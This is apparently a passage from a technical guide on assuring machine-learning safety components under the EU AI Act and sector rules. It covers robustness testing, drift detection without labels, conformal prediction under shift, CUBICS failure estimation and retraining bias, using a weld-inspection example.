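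The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Because Article 72 covers only those systems, it probably has little practical effect so far. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The guidance will include an optional template.

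For many critical systems, including aircraft, cars, trains and now machinery, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and each sector's own rules must supply the rest. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* sets out the new text for machinery and aviation. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, and these must reflect both Article 15 and Article 72. New aviation rules must take account of the part of the Act that contains Article 15, but the text does not mention Article 72, so monitoring in service depends on aviation's own system.

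The change for machinery is controversial. In their opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise the driver's colleague. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that workers must wait until August 2028 for AI-specific legal protection. But the Act's own rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same day, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission is late or writes weaker requirements.

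Renault's weld component may not count as high-risk. The European Union now defines a safety component as part of a product or AI system that either has a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. The inspection station stays in the factory and is not part of the car. Renault would still need a safety case, because a missed defect is just as dangerous whether or not the component is legally high-risk.

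### Is the robustness duty too vague to test?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptable limits. They argue that nobody can test "robustness" until the provider says which aspect of performance must stay stable and under which disturbances. For Renault's welds, the provider could require the miss rate for defects to stay stable under blur up to a stated level. But a provider that chose to test whether overall accuracy stayed stable under very slight blur could also say that it had tested robustness.

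The vagueness is partly deliberate. One law covers both school grading and medical devices, so it cannot state a blur limit for weld photographs, and its drafters left such details to technical standards. But those standards are late, which is one of the Omnibus's stated reasons for postponing the duties. The standards may also remain general. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, for example, lets each organisation set and justify its own pass mark.

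Tamponi and colleagues propose adding domain-specific standards that would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. They also want a shared collection of methods and benchmarks that providers can update, because fixed standards soon become outdated. Until such standards exist, a provider can derive its robustness limit from the failure budget, which gives an assessor a calculation to check even though the law sets no numerical limit.

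### Aviation, road vehicles and the Spanish guide

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the Act in connecting the three properties. In its non-binding concept paper, EASA asks for evidence of robustness, an indication of confidence in the component's outputs, and monitoring of whether inputs stay within the operating domain. The concept paper's second issue dates from March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. In a 2026 paper on its approach, EASA says its themes are most useful when considered together "rather than as separate checklists".

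EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In September 2026, the agency was still moving towards such requirements (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

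Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system's operation into evidence about the machine-learning component, so applicants still have to work out some of the links themselves. The runway engineers had the same difficulty when they had to turn "mist" into ranges of contrast and brightness.

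The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, so applicants should confirm its status with their certification authority before relying on it. For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Under this voluntary specification, developers provide an assurance argument covering development and operation, and set the numerical limits themselves.

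Spain's AI supervisory agency gives more practical detail in its non-binding guide to Article 15, which includes an annex on robustness and uncertainty (AESIA, 2025). The annex recommends calibrating a model's probabilities and using uncertainty estimates to monitor whether accuracy and robustness are deteriorating. The guide also recommends that the system alert the people responsible when its robustness is compromised, and shut down if nobody responds within a safe time. Its worked examples are a detector of false police complaints and a system for promoting employees, so engineers have to adapt the guidance to cameras and control systems.

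AESIA's guide thus links uncertainty to monitoring, and monitoring to a fallback. But neither the guide nor the Act sets out a test that measures robustness, uncertainty and monitoring on the same disturbed inputs, so a team could follow either one and still write a separate report on each property.

### Detecting drift without labels

Once the component is in service, its engineers need to know whether the claims still hold, but they rarely learn the correct answer for each input. AESIA distinguishes a change in the inputs, P(*X*), from a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(*Y*|*X*). Worse vibration changes P(*X*) by blurring more photographs. If Renault adopts a stricter definition of a defective weld, P(*Y*|*X*) changes while the photographs stay the same.

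Engineers can detect the first kind of change from the inputs alone, for instance with the batch-distance monitors described earlier. They need to set the alarm level carefully, because a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate raises three or four false alarms a year, and a test on very large batches can flag a change too small to matter.

To estimate whether a change has harmed performance, AESIA recommends confidence-based performance estimation. The basic idea is to add up the component's own stated chances of error. If it labels *n* welds OK and gives weld *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being defective, then:

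expected number of missed defects = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

If 1,000 accepted welds have an average stated defect probability of 0.2%, the estimate is 2 missed defects. This holds only while the probabilities are calibrated. If blur reduces the stated probabilities to a quarter of their true values, the expected number of missed defects is 8. In the satellite experiment described earlier, such an estimate would have hidden much of the fall in accuracy under cloud.

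Analysing inputs and outputs alone cannot reliably detect a change in P(*Y*|*X*), so somebody has to check a sample of accepted outputs. Suppose Renault inspected a random 1% of the welds labelled OK. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 accepted welds is defective, it would need about 3,000 inspections that find no defect, and the line would have to pass about 300,000 welds to supply them. An audit of this size can confirm a slow trend but would be too late to catch a sudden fault, so the engineers also need the label-free checks.

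### Conformal methods for changing data

When the data has shifted, engineers may be able to adjust the prediction sets instead of taking the component out of service. One method reweights the calibration data, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration example gets a weight:

*w*(*x*) = frequency of *x* in operation / frequency of *x* in the calibration set

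The component then sets its threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose 5% of the calibration images are blurred, and the ordinary threshold covers 99.5% of sharp images and 90% of blurred ones, so average coverage is 99%. If blur later affects 40% of images, coverage falls to 95.7%, although the network has not changed. Reweighting counts each blurred calibration image 8 times and each sharp one about 0.63 times, and raises the threshold until average coverage under the new mix is 99% again.

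Reweighting needs no new labels, but it assumes that the relation between images and correct labels is unchanged, that the engineers know the weights accurately, and that the calibration set contains every kind of image that now occurs. If vibration causes stronger blur than any in the calibration set, there are no comparable images to reweight, and the domain monitor has to reject the blurred images. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which in this example is only about 280 for 1,000 calibration images.

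Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no assumption about how the data changes. After each output, the component adjusts the miss rate *α*ₜ that it uses to set its threshold:

*α*ₜ₊₁ = *α*ₜ + *γ*(*α* − missₜ)

*α* is the target miss rate, *γ* is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the prediction set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and *γ* = 0.005, each miss lowers *α*ₜ by 0.495 percentage points, which enlarges the prediction sets, while each success raises it by only 0.005 points. Three misses close together would push *α*ₜ below zero, and the component would return every label for about the next 100 inputs.

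Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target over time, even if an opponent chooses the data. Convergence can be slow. With these settings, the miss rate after 10,000 outputs is guaranteed only to be within 2 percentage points of the target, so it could be 3%. Guaranteeing 0.1 points takes about 200,000 outputs. The misses can also cluster, for example in fog, without violating the guarantee, as long as the average is right.

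The method needs the true answer after each prediction, which a temperature forecaster can get by waiting. Renault's component doesn't get it for the welds it labels OK, because nobody inspects them, and these include all the defects it misses. If it adapted only to the welds that operators review, it would adjust its prediction sets to the wrong group.

### Estimating failure by situation

Engineers can also use evidence from operation to update the failure rate in the safety case. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes doing this separately for each situation in the operating domain, such as "rain, high wind, night". The component can collect the evidence in shadow mode, where it processes real inputs while another system stays in control.

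For each situation, CUBICS counts successes *r* and failures *s*. It then calculates the estimated success rate and an uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates:

estimate = (*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The prior *a* is the success rate the engineers assume before they have data, usually 0.5. When the component's situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, a failure with a 0.8 probability of having occurred in rain and a 0.2 probability of having occurred in dry weather adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the situations' estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

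In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates converged on the known failure rates. The situation was always known exactly, so the simulation did not test the divided counts. Herd and colleagues then applied CUBICS to an object detector on 10,000 labelled road images. The table shows how well the detector found people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
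|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure doesn't show the poor result in fog. Combining the separate estimates gives the same average, 65.3%, but about 21 times the uncertainty, because CUBICS accounts for the situations with little data.

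Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case as one where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. The data supports a harsher reading. If the 22 cases are independent, the true success rate is between about 8% and 45%, with 95% confidence, so the detector is almost certainly worse in this fog than on average. The engineers should exclude these conditions until they have evidence of better performance. (Several of the people may have appeared in the same image, which would widen the range.)

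Rare situations are also the most sensitive to mistakes about the context. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving evidence from clear days into other situations, and concluded that such errors mainly make the estimates less distinct and do not cause overconfidence. But the formulas suggest a more serious problem in fog. If CUBICS wrongly assigned 1% of the clear-day evidence to foggy dawns, the estimated success rate there would rise from 25% to 51%, and the stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. The divided counts could have the same effect if the component gave fog a 1% probability on every clear day.

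CUBICS also assumes a fixed failure rate in each situation and never discounts old evidence, a weakness in service that Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a dirty lens cut the success rate on clear days from 65% to 40%. After 500 more people, the estimate would still be 62%. Giving recent evidence more weight would reveal the fall sooner, but would leave less data for each estimate. The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 combinations. CUBICS therefore suits a few conditions that strongly affect performance, used alongside a faster drift monitor.

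### Why rejected inputs bias the retraining data

Data from operation can also be used for retraining, but the component influences which inputs get labels. Suppose that, of 100,000 welds, Renault's component refers 5,000 to the operator, and 1,000 of these are defective. It classifies the other 95,000 as OK, including 400 defective ones. If the engineers retrain on the reviewed welds, 20% of their new data is defective, compared with 1.4% of all welds. A network trained on this mix may overestimate the chance of a defect, and its probabilities will need recalibration.

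The new data also contains none of the 400 missed defects, which are the examples the network most needs. Adding the accepted welds with the component's own labels would make this worse, because the network would learn that those 400 are sound. If the rejected images were left out, the new training set would lack blurred and unusual photographs, and the next network might handle them even less well.

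A random audit reduces the bias. If Renault inspected 1% of the accepted welds, it would label 950 welds and find about 4 of the missed defects. Counting each audited weld 100 times and each reviewed weld once restores the true proportions. Four examples are too few to teach a network much about these defects, but they can show the engineers what kind of weld to look for.

Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning in service to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. AESIA sensibly extends its advice to systems that engineers retrain from time to time. However, the complaint detector it uses as an example could still have this bias. Police officers record the true answer when they notice an error by the system, and the police later retrain the system on those cases. If officers do not investigate a genuine complaint that the system labelled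 false, the error may never reach the training data.

### What to repeat after a change

AESIA asks providers to update the robustness documentation with new evidence after every relevant change to the model, every retraining and every change of operating context. The links between the claims show which evidence a change affects.

| Change | Repeat | May still be valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Disturbance sweeps, certificates, calibration, monitors that read the network, attacks and joint tests | Input checks such as brightness; operator tests, if the alarm rate has not risen |
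| New camera, lens or lamp | Data collection, input limits and all the tests above | Proofs that the rules' code is correct |
| New monitor threshold | Missed errors, false alarms, coverage among accepted outputs and the fallback's workload | Disturbance sweeps of the network alone |
| New processor or software conversion | Comparison of outputs on the same inputs; timing | Earlier results, if the differences stay within a justified limit |
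| New operating condition | Domain definition, failure budget and tests in that condition | Results for the old conditions, with new weights |

A new camera can require more work than a new network because the old images may no longer represent what the component receives. The meaning of a blur limit can also change, since a level of 700 may hide more or less of the weld on the new camera than on the old one.

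When engineers change a threshold, they can often recalculate its effects from stored scores without running the network again. But they need fresh data for the final check, because they used the stored scores to choose the new threshold. They also have to measure coverage again among the accepted outputs, because the new threshold changes which outputs the system accepts.

AESIA suggests releasing a new version to a small group of users first. In a critical system, shadow mode is safer because the old version stays in control. It also reduces the number of inspections needed to compare the versions. If they label only 600 of 100,000 welds differently, engineers can find out which version makes fewer errors by inspecting those 600. These inspections don't reveal the errors that both versions make, so the engineers still need a random audit to check the failure budget.

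High-risk systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's postponed duties begin are generally exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. They must then comply fully, which includes undergoing a new conformity assessment. A provider that plans to retrain an older component should therefore decide beforehand whether the update counts as a significant change, and record its reasons in the safety case.
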